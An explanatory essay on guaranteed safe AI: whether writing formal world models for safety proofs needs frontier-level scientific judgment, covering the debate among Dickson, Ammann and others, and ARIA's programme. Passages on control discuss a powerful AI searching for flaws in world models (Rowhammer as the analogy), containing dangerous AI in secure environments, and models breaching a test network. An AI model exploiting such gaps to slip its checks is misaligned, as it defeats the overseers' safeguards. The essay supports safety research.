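# Whether building formal world models demands frontier-level scientific judgment

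## What a formal world model is and which parts of building one call for judgment

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. Engineers write such descriptions for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists write similar ones to simulate epidemics and particle collisions. In AI safety, the term refers more specifically to the model used to prove that an AI's actions stay within stated limits. The proof needs this model because it must account for the consequences of those actions. Some researchers want to let a powerful AI act only after a computer has checked such a proof.

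*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. Its case for them starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof covers every case in the model at once, but none outside it. A machine can check each line of the proof, but no machine check shows that the model is true of the world. A person or an AI therefore has to write a good enough model. Researchers disagree about whether that takes the open-ended scientific reasoning of the most capable AI, or whether people, weaker AI systems and cautious modelling methods are enough.

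### The three components and what they guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model describes the effects of the AI's actions. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the specification holds in the world model, or at least computes a bound on the probability of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes. A policy is the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on past observations. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, so the policy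 is judged against the world model rather than the world itself.

A 100-litre water tank illustrates the consequence. A controller reads the level every 5 seconds and shuts the inlet valve if the reading is above 85 litres. In the world model, at most 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is shut. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

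If a reading is 85 litres or lower, the valve stays open and at most 5 × 2 = 10 litres enter before the next reading, so the level is at most 95. If a reading is above 85, the valve shuts and the level stops rising. This proves that a tank that starts at 85 litres or below never passes 95.

If the pipe can in fact deliver 4 litres a second, a tank that stands at 85 at one reading can reach 105 by the next and overflow. The proof's arithmetic is still correct, since 85 + 10 is 95, but its figure of 2 litres a second was a false claim about the world. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues describe a guarantee as holding "relative to" a world model.

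A guarantee can include an allowance for error in the model. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank model has a one-in-a-million chance of error per reading, that probability is at least 98.3 per cent for a day, which has 17,280 readings, but the lower bound for a year is only about 0.2 per cent. The tank may well do better than these lower bounds, but the guarantee weakens quickly over long periods, and someone still has to justify the one-in-a-million figure.

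The gap between a valid proof and a true conclusion also appears in experiments. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, had an AI system learn the rules of an unfamiliar computer game by playing it, write the rules in Lean (a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof), and prove the minimum cost of winning a level. They used two levels whose minimum costs, 19 and 36, they already knew from exhaustive search. All six runs produced proofs that passed the checker, but only four stated the right minimum. The other two gave 20 and 47 because the system had learned rules that were too restrictive. In one run it had missed that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it, and in the other it had blamed a failed shot on limited range when the terrain was the cause. When told only that a lower-cost win existed, the system found both faults and proved correct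 bounds. The researchers could give that hint because they had searched every move in the game, but outside games there is usually nobody who knows that a better answer exists.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Harder approaches tend to rank higher, but the scale does not measure difficulty.

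| Level | What serves as the world model | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions sit in the training data and the design of the AI | Nobody |
| 1 | A black-box simulator | A training process, from data |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | A machine-learning system; people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists already hold |
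| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | People or machine learning; human experts audit the whole |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics | Engineers by hand, or AI whose output passes the extra checks |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody writes a model; the work moves to the specification |

For the tank, a Level 1 model is a neural network trained on the tank's records. It predicts the next reading, but nobody can inspect how it does so. At Level 2, a learning system proposes many accounts of what drives the inflow, each with a probability, and engineers check whether their own account is among the likely ones. At Level 3, engineers go through the chosen account line by line. At Level 4, the bound on inflow follows from fluid mechanics, but somebody still has to measure the pipe and the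 water pressure because physics alone does not determine them. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law.

Level 5 is the strongest and, for most purposes, the least useful. "The controller sends the command to close whenever its reading is above 85" is a property of the controller's program, so it can hold whatever the world is like, but it doesn't establish whether the tank overflows. A specification about outcomes nearly always needs some model of how the program's outputs affect them.

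Much of machine learning uses "world model" in the Level 1 sense, to mean a learned predictor of the results of actions. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys work on such predictors and warns that accurate prediction is not by itself evidence of safety, since an error in the observations or the memory can still lead to an unsafe decision. One attempt to combine the two senses is *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build alongside it a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can work on.

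One system can mix levels. Its designers might model the sensors very strictly and the people around it much more loosely. AI can also contribute at several levels. If a language model writes a world model as a readable program, Dalrymple and colleagues place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly anyone audits it. The scale doesn't specify how capable the language model must be. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, covers a similar range, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and calls them challenging to construct.

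### Where judgment enters

Building a model involves choosing its contents, fitting its parameters, setting bounds on what is unknown, writing the model in a formal language, and checking it. Modellers move back and forth between these steps, but some require more scientific judgment than others. Scientific judgment here means choosing what a model contains and assumes when there is no set procedure for doing so.

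Building a model starts with its structure, which is the set of quantities in it and the equations or rules that link them, before anyone fits a number. The tank model has a level, a valve and an inflow, and its valve shuts instantly. This is an idealization, a deliberately false assumption that keeps the model simple. If the real valve takes 3 seconds to close, the level can be at 95 litres when the command is sent, and another 6 litres can enter, so that the tank overflows at 101 litres even though the inflow never exceeded 2 litres a second. Measuring the inflow more accurately would not have exposed this fault, because finding it required someone to consider how long the valve takes to close.

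Dalrymple and colleagues require only that a model cover the effects that bear on the safety specification, in enough detail for the specification and the model's use. If the specification concerned bacteria in the water, the tank model would need to include temperature but probably not the speed of the valve. Deciding which effects bear on the specification is itself a judgment about how the world works, and the case for needing a very capable scientific mind looks strongest at this step.

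Fitting the parameters is more routine. These are the numbers that the modeller estimates or assumes once the structure is fixed, and statistics provides procedures for estimating them and their margins of error. But these procedures do not establish whether the measurements represent future conditions. For example, a month of readings from a dry summer may be a poor guide to the pressure in the pipe in January.

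Bounding an unknown quantity is less demanding than predicting it. The tank model allows any inflow from 0 to 2 litres a second, without forecasting the rate or assigning probabilities, an approach computer scientists call nondeterminism. If the real inflow always stays in that range and the rest of the model is right, the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real tank can show, and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The modeller lists what a person might do, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every item on the list.

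For the tank, the proof works with any bound up to 3 litres a second, since 85 + 5 × 3 = 100. The modeller therefore needs to know only that the inflow cannot exceed 3 litres a second, which an engineer with a pipe catalogue may be able to establish. But a bound can be too generous to be useful. With a bound of 3.5 litres a second, the model allows an overflow, so no proof exists for this controller.

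Writing the model formally is the step that machines now do best. Formalization means rewriting a description whose content is already settled in a language a computer can check, but the content is often less settled than it looks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models written descriptions of nine simple games and asked for formal models that listed the players, the states, the possible actions and the chances of each result. Each language model made three attempts per game, producing 135 formal models in total. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical audit of whether they ran and were consistent, but only 28 matched the researchers' own model of the same game. The faulty models usually included structure that the description did not support. For example, one language model invented bid amounts that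 the description had excluded and expanded a compact game to 101 states.

Two sound models can divide a situation differently, so a mismatch is not always an error, and the comparison penalizes some harmless differences. But invented bids change which strategies exist in the game, so a proof about the enlarged game may not hold in the original. Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the hard part is "choosing a formalization", by which they mean choosing what the model contains: its players, states and actions.

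A machine can confirm that a model is consistent and that a proof follows from it. Checking whether the model fits the world takes experiments and expert review, and someone has to decide which experiments would expose a fault. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency, Ammann expects this division to become sharper as AI takes over the search for proofs. Trust would then depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which she wants people to audit carefully.

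Checking can continue after deployment. A runtime monitor is a program that compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. In the tank example, a rise of more than 10 litres between readings would mean that the assumed limit was wrong, and the monitor could shut a second valve. If the inflow had been 4 litres a second from the start, the monitor would detect it while the tank was still half empty. If the inflow jumped to that rate only when the tank held 85 litres, the tank would overflow before the next reading. A monitor therefore reduces the need for foresight, but someone must still judge how quickly things can go wrong.

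### Two meanings of "frontier-level"

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and that level of capability keeps rising. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives one measure of the rise, Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. Loss reflects how well a model compresses text before later training teaches it particular skills, and lower is better. It has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. ARIA had set aside £18 million to fine-tune AI systems for its programme, but Ammann reports that the agency moved the money to software tools after frontier progress was faster than it expected.

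The claim that building world models requires frontier-level judgment can mean that the work needs the best AI of the day, or that it needs an AI capable enough to be dangerous. A task can need one without needing the other. If the best AI of the day is harmless, using it for the task is expensive but not dangerous. A task that needs only a cheaper system, well behind the frontier, may still be risky if such systems can already do serious harm.

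Danger matters more for guaranteed safe AI, because the proposals aim to make dangerous AI usable. If only a dangerous AI can write an adequate world model, people must rely on its work before they have the guarantee that was supposed to justify relying on it. Dalrymple and colleagues address the danger of using AI for proofs. They think that systems below level 4 of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels could automate much of the verifier's work, where level 4 and above stand roughly for human-level and superhuman intelligence. Their example is an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would learn little about the outside world. An AI that writes world models can't be restricted in this way, because it needs to know about the world it models.

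The danger is no longer hypothetical. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of that model and its successor on a simulated company network that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. With their cyber safeguards off, both models broke in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five language models that Djaffal and colleagues had writing world models, never did.

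## The dispute over how capable the AI that writes the models must be

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that AI would probably not be much help in writing world models until it was too late. His essay was about the limits of formal verification, which means proving by strict deduction that a system has some property. Nora Ammann answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered his essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* the two most substantive critiques she knew of.

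### Dickson's argument

Dickson is sceptical by default, because a proof that a drone can never hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, some should exist by now. He knows of none for any engineered system in the physical world. One of the nearest cases he found is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. One analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so the proof did not cover the other 80 per cent.

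He then considers whether better AI would change this:

1. AI is likely to help with finding proofs.
2. Many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing the model and the specification, and there is much less evidence that AI can transform that work.
3. Human experts have spent something like millions of hours on the underlying problems over several decades, and the results are still far from what the proofs would need.
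4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as people usually define it, matches a human expert at any task. It would add more of the same labour, and even several orders of magnitude more might not be enough.
5. Major help will therefore come from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human experts, if it comes at all.
6. That is too late, because serious threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons are already here or will be soon.

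Dickson presents the fifth step as a sensible assumption and does not claim to have proved it. Ammann, summarizing the critique, gives a second reason the help would come too late: an AI able to provide it would already be too dangerous.

Nobody in the dispute contests the first step. The other steps depend on how good the models have to be, what has held modellers back, and what AI can now do.

### How good the models have to be

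Dickson's standard for biology is accurate prediction. He argues that knowing what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The whole-body simulation would also need a starting state. A Google team took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds is just as doubtful about a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe. He thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

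The defenders mostly agree that prediction of this kind is out of reach, but they deny needing it. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a highly accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself amount to an AGI, and listing possible behaviours avoids the need for one. Ammann similarly suggests a model that bounds what a virus could do instead of predicting the course of an illness.

She also points out that a model can skip fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. Three extra springs represented the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most human players. This shows that a crude model can support skilled behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about safety because, as Ammann says, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber,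 and a robot that misjudges a shot only loses a point.

Her more important concession is that the method has a limited scope. She thinks it suits fields with "a solid scientific understanding" that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson's third step is much weaker for the fields she recommends, because the decades of expert work he counts as a failure have produced usable models of grids. But her limits also exclude several of the threats he cares about most, including disinformation and most of what people mean by loss of control. Ammann answers that secure power, water and computer systems would reduce the damage a hostile person or AI could do. That is a narrower benefit than a guarantee about the AI itself.

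Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson in the comments on the essay. He argued that engineers already have precise models of bearings, bridges and circuits, with tables of measured values, and that the main task is to write this knowledge in a form a computer can check. He wrote that nothing he and Tegmark propose needs new physics or mathematics beyond the ability of today's graduate students. In his example, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a body that had approved them, so it would not have to work out whether a sequence is harmful. The proof would cover the machine's hardware. This removes most of the biology from the world model, though somebody still has to decide which sequences to sign.

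Another commenter objected that the rules for building bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wrote that weak models are often good enough against ordinary people, but a powerful AI would search for the places where they are wrong.

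His example is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Engineers model memory as cells that keep their value until a program changes them, which is accurate in ordinary use. But an attacker who repeatedly accesses the same cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones, and use this to steal cryptographic keys. A model good enough for one user may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one. This is a better reason than Dickson's hours of labour to expect world models to need exceptional judgment, because a more capable AI requires a better model to constrain it.

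Ammann suggests limiting that AI's choices: the verifier could require a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, and could not pick one with a hidden harmful effect from many acceptable answers. The protection is incomplete, because if the world model is wrong, the only answer it permits may itself be unsafe.

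### Whether expert-level AI would be enough

In the fourth step, Dickson treats AGI as a larger supply of a kind of labour that has already fallen short. But that supply could be much larger, since ten thousand AI agents, each working at the pace of one expert, would do a million hours of work in a little over four days. The step holds only if something other than a shortage of labour is limiting modellers.

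The shortage of measurements could plausibly be the obstacle, since reading alone can't produce a map of a brain. But a superintelligence would need those measurements too. It might design better instruments or get by with less data, but Dickson doesn't argue for either. If data is the obstacle, his reasoning supports running more experiments at least as well as waiting for a more capable AI.

The step also puts ability on a single scale, from below expert to expert to superhuman, but real systems are uneven. Ammann notes in the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme that AI already writes code at superhuman levels in narrow settings. An AI could likewise be much better than any expert at finding inconsistencies in a model but worse at noticing important omissions. Whether such a system could do the work would depend on which of these abilities the model required and which of them people could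 supply.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a different reason for optimism. Many of the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that makes and reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires it to predict the results of its actions. So if AI can become that dangerous, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

They meant this as an answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model even in principle, and it is a reasonable one. It is a much weaker answer to Dickson, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form nobody can audit, and it would arrive together with the danger. The AI also has an easier task than the people trying to contain it, because it can choose a plan that involves only situations it understands, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

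### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that checks programs against general rules by trying many random inputs. He estimates that about a million developers use it. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods, but he objects that the world model in guaranteed safe AI leaves the original problem unsolved because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather that person did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or would not be a problem.

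Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that outsiders can then audit the assumptions, and that developers can reuse one model for many AI systems, which spreads the effort of building it.

These are real advantages, but the proof needs stronger assumptions than the threat analysis does. A threat analysis of the water tank is useful if it shows that the pipe will probably not deliver more than 2 litres a second. The proof needs a limit that the flow never exceeds, or a justified figure for the chance that it will. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this extra precision needs a source, and for a poorly understood system there may not be one.

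His alternative also requires scientific judgment, because deciding which threats matter is much the same task as deciding what a world model should contain. If people can do this well enough for threat modelling, they have already made many of the choices that a formal model needs. His objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the formal model is worth the extra work, but it does not show that only a superintelligence could write one.

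### Whether AI can help with modelling yet

Ammann replies directly to Dickson that AI should assist human modellers. It could draft part of a model on request, suggest changes, and produce cases that would surprise the modeller, which may reveal a gap. She does not want to automate the work fully, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and possibly to deliberate deception. She proposes training narrow systems to be very good at the modelling language and to produce output that experts can read and check.

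In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA divided the work between two levels of AI. AI at or below human level would help experts write the models and specifications. A much more advanced AI, too risky to release, would work inside a secure environment, searching for solutions and proving that they met the specification. This reverses the order Dickson expects, because the more dangerous system does the mathematics and the weaker one helps with the science. The arrangement depends on experts catching the weaker system's mistakes.

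The evidence on whether AI can fill the assistant's role has changed since 2024. Dickson wrote that AI had shown no sign that it would soon produce complete and usable rule-based models of physics. His broader claim, that there is little sign of AI transforming modelling, is more relevant because the defenders do not need complete models. That claim is now too pessimistic for small problems. In game experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Djaffal and colleagues, AI wrote formal models that ran, though they were not always correct.

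Games are much simpler than power grids, and neither experiment tested the strongest AI models of late 2026. But in both experiments, the errors were mostly about what the world model should contain, which Dickson expected to be the hard part. A weaker version of his second step still holds: AI can now draft world models quickly, but somebody has to check their contents.

### ARIA's change of course

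ARIA had to decide how far to rely on progress in general-purpose AI. Its £59 million programme, which Dalrymple then directed, set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to work on specialised machine learning. Under the April 2025 call, the organisation was to build AI that helps to write world models, AI that reasons consistently from them, and AI that checks safety, and to train controllers that could pass the checks. The call for the main award set a deadline of 1 October 2025.

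The agency dropped the award close to that deadline. Dalrymple explained why in an interview dated 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to think it more likely than not that he would select no team, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, supported this assessment.

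ARIA later cancelled a second call, for applications that control physical systems, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would withhold high-risk AI from open release, and ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy such systems. Frontier AI then advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and the agency concluded that companies would not withhold them. Dalrymple also argued that software gives faster feedback than physical systems and that the programme needed to have an effect sooner.

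Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, starts with cybersecurity in her May 2026 plan and expects to move on to hardware and physical systems as the tools improve. She describes scientific modelling, including climate, epidemics and economies, as a further frontier. Causes in these fields are often uncertain, and she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A checker might then confirm that the parts of an epidemic model agree with one another, but not that the model is right about the disease.

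ARIA now depends on AI companies for abilities it had planned to fund directly. The change is smaller than the sum suggests, since the cancelled project would also have started from a frontier model and trained it further. The agency chose the systems it expected to be available anyway and did not compare frontier models with weaker ones at writing world models, so its decision is not evidence that weaker ones would fail.

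The decision is also limited evidence that frontier models are good enough. Dalrymple's forecast was about "many" abilities, and help with world models was one of four objectives. The chart published with his interview tracks performance on software research and development, where a program can often test the result. It doesn't show whether the same progress extends to choosing the contents of a scientific model.

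Ammann writes that how much help people can get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists among her unresolved questions whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

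## Deciding what to include, what to leave out and at what level to describe it

A modeller who tried to include everything would never finish. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, guessed that a complete model of interacting species would need 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which "would require a lifetime each" to measure. The equations were too hard for the computers of 1966, and even a solution would have been a mass of sums and products that meant nothing to a biologist. Computers are much faster now, but the parameters would still have to be measured.

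Modellers therefore leave things out, and Levins argued that in doing so they give up generality, realism or precision. Fisheries biologists gave up generality. They measured a few quantities for one species and made precise short-term forecasts. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey, ignored time lags, and hoped that the errors would cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision. He specified only whether a curve rose or fell, so his conclusions were inequalities. One was that species use a wider range of habitats where conditions are uncertain.

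Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, disputed the trade-off, arguing in part that the three properties cannot always vary independently. Levins replied that he had described tendencies among biologists and not meant his list to be complete. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* defends the trade-off as a practical one that arises because living systems are complex and modellers have limited abilities. On that reading, a more capable modeller could give up less but would still have to choose which properties to favour.

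A safety proof about one water tank can give up generality, because it need not apply to other tanks. It can also give up precision if it errs on the cautious side, but it can give up much less realism. Levins noted that general models omit factors with small effects, and also factors with large effects "but only in rare cases". Omitting them is reasonable in a study of how species usually evolve, but a safety proof is largely about those rare cases.

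The reason for an idealization also matters. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguishes three kinds. In Galilean idealization, the modeller distorts the system to make the problem solvable and hopes to remove the distortion later. In minimalist idealization, the modeller includes only the main causes, because more detail would obscure the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models that contradict one another and use each for a different purpose. A minimalist model may explain an outbreak very well and still be a poor basis for a safety proof, because the modeller deliberately left out the lesser causes and never intended to restore them.

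### Five choices

The modeller has to start with the question the model is meant to answer. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that a model is good or bad only for a purpose, and that its fitness depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how closely it resembles the world. For example, a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal motion cannot show how ocean currents will change as greenhouse gases accumulate, though it may serve for other questions. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists apply this principle. When estimating future warming, they gave some models in a recent international set less weight, or none, but they did not do so for some other variables.

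Modellers who first settle what question the model must answer can judge each later choice by whether it helps answer that question. Researchers who modelled the Rhine delta in the Netherlands had five years to rank flood and water policies up to 2100. They needed a model fast enough to try many policies, so a slower and more detailed one would have been worse. In guaranteed safe AI, the safety specification supplies most of the question, but even an accurate model is inadequate if the verifier cannot complete a proof with it. People typically discover that a question was badly chosen when a model that did well at one task fails at another they had assumed was similar.

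The modeller next sets the boundary between what the model explains and what it takes as given. A narrow boundary leaves less to measure and prove, but it fails when something outside it reacts to what happens inside. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A safety record from the early months would then be a poor guide, as would a world model that treated other drivers' habits as fixed. For each item treated as fixed, the modeller can ask whether the system could change it during the period the proof covers, which in this case takes knowledge of drivers as well as cars.

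The variables are the quantities inside the boundary that the model tracks. Levins observed that a few well-chosen variables can stand for many others. Population geneticists, for example, use "fitness" to summarize everything in an animal's physiology that affects how many offspring it leaves. He called such quantities sufficient parameters because they contain most of the information that matters at their level. But different causes can produce the same value, so the value doesn't reveal the cause. The variables are inadequate if two situations with the same values go on to develop differently. Suppose two tanks each hold 90 litres, one with its valve shut and the other with its valve still closing. Their levels will go on to differ, but a model that records only the current level represents them identically.

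Choosing variables also involves choosing scales of time and length. The modeller can hold constant anything that changes much more slowly than the process of interest, and may be able to use an average for anything that changes much faster. Population geneticists used to ignore changes in the numbers and ages of animals, while ecologists ignored evolution. This made sense as long as evolution was much slower than those changes. Levins wrote that evidence was growing that the two happened at similar speeds, so biologists had to model them together. Signs of a poor choice of scale include a supposed constant that drifts and results that change when the modeller shortens the time step.

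The modeller then decides which mechanisms to drop. The founders of population genetics knew that environments vary, but assumed a constant one. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of constant selection at those two values, so including the variation would have complicated the mathematics without changing the answer.

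Sometimes the answer does change. In the standard equation for a population of size x,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

r is the rate of growth when the population is small and K is the number the habitat can support. Biologists had derived from it that a higher r leads to a smaller average population, because a fast-growing population also crashes faster whenever it exceeds K. Levins added a term −px for animals that outside predators kill. The population now settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it is 500 if r is 0.2 and 800 if r is 0.5. One extra term reversed the conclusion.

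Richard Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifying assumptions, and trusting the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". This works only if the assumptions are independent. If every model omits predators, their agreement is no evidence that predators do not matter.

Putting the missing mechanism back is a more direct check, but it is often hard. Knuuttila and Morgan examine the difficulties in *Deidealization*. Luo and Chua (2026) answer in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that a modeller can justify an idealization without completely reversing it, and they draw on physics for other ways to justify one.

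One common justification for leaving something out of a model is that a nearly ideal system should behave nearly like the ideal one. *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that this does not always hold. A model of a hockey puck on ice that leaves out friction gives nearly the right position after one second. But it also predicts that the puck will never stop, when a real puck eventually does, however slippery the ice is.

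### One epidemic at two levels

Epidemiologists often divide a population into three compartments: people who can catch the disease, people who have it and can pass it on, and people who have recovered and are immune. Two parameters set how fast people move between compartments, and the model treats everyone in a compartment as alike. An agent-based model instead represents each person separately and simulates who meets whom.

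Suppose a disease is spreading in a town of 10,000 people. A thousand of them, such as shop assistants and bus drivers, each meet 18 people a day, and the other 9,000 each meet 2. People are infectious for 5 days on average, and each meeting with a susceptible person has a 4 per cent chance of passing on the disease. Half of all meetings are with one of the busy thousand, because 1,000 × 18 equals 9,000 × 2.

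In the agent-based model, a busy person who catches the disease early on infects 90 × 0.04 = 3.6 others on average, and a quiet person infects 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. Half the new cases are busy people, so each new case infects 2 others on average, and the number of infectious people doubles about every three and a half days.

An epidemiologist can fit the three-compartment model to the first weeks of the outbreak without knowing any of this. The fit gives 2 infections per case and the same doubling time as the detailed model. If 5 people are infectious today, both models give about 20 a week from now. The coarse model is as good as the detailed one for predicting next week's cases, and it needs far less data.

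The compartment model greatly overestimates how many people will eventually catch the disease. Its final share infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−2z), which gives about 80 per cent, or 8,000 people. In the agent-based model the total is about 2,500, because the busy people catch the disease early, become immune and stop spreading it. In the compartment model, 1,000 doses of a perfect vaccine reduce infections per case from 2 to 1.8, and the outbreak continues. In the agent-based model, giving those doses to the busy thousand reduces infections per case to 0.2, and the outbreak dies out. Both models fit the early data equally well, so nobody could have detected the compartment model's errors from its fit.

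These errors at least exaggerate the danger, but a different way of setting the coarse model's parameters hides it. Suppose the epidemiologist surveys the town and finds that people meet 3.6 others a day on average. Each case then has 18 meetings over 5 days and causes 18 × 0.04 = 0.72 infections, so 5 initial cases lead to about 18 in all. A verifier could correctly prove that in this model an outbreak starting from 5 cases never reaches 20 people, even though the real town was on course for 2,500.

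The agent-based model gets this right because it records how much people's contacts vary, and most of its other detail is unnecessary for these questions. Splitting each of the three compartments into busy and quiet people would give almost the same results with six compartments. The important step was noticing that the variation mattered. For early growth, even a single parameter is enough. It is the average number of meetings weighted by how often people are met, which is 50 over the infectious period, and 50 × 0.04 = 2. The plain average of 18 looks just as reasonable to someone who has not thought about how the disease spreads.

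Individual agents become necessary when chance matters. The compartment equations allow the number of infectious people to fall to a thousandth of a person and then grow into a second wave months later. In a real town, the outbreak ends if the last infectious person infects nobody.

### Where the equations of fluid flow stop applying

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance with a velocity at every point. Engineers use them to calculate how air flows over wings and how blood flows through medical devices. As Quanta Magazine's *Theory of Fluids Enters the 21st Century* (2026) explains, they are enormously successful even though they leave out the particles that make up matter.

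For nearly two centuries nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in these equations. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September 2026. It proved that infinite speeds can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved the same without any outside force and produced a version of the proof in Lean. Tao (2026) outlines their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller sizes, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

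No real fluid does this. In such a flow, the speed doubles each time the pattern's width halves. A pattern in air that began 1 centimetre wide with a speed of 1 metre a second would reach 500 metres a second by the time it was 0.02 millimetres wide. That is faster than sound, but the equations assume that the fluid cannot be compressed, which is reasonable for air only well below the speed of sound. At less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, the pattern would be no wider than the distance an air molecule travels between collisions, and the air could no longer be treated as a continuous substance.

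The equations may become incomplete even sooner. *Thermal noise competes with turbulent fluctuations below millimeter scales* (2021) estimates that the random motion of molecules matters in turbulent flow at sizes far larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. The estimate rests on theory and simplified simulations, since almost nobody has measured turbulence at such small sizes. In *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory*, Eyink (2024) points out that the equations include the friction that molecules cause but not the random motion that must accompany it. He therefore denies that their exact solutions have "fundamental physical significance", though he accepts the equations as a reasonably accurate model down to about the size of the smallest eddies.

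The proofs are correct, and engineers can keep working much as before. In a post of 3 September, before either proof appeared, Tao (2026) wrote that an infinite speed in the equations would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Florian Schaefer of New York University similarly told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations have "a certain regime of validity" and that engineers work inside it.

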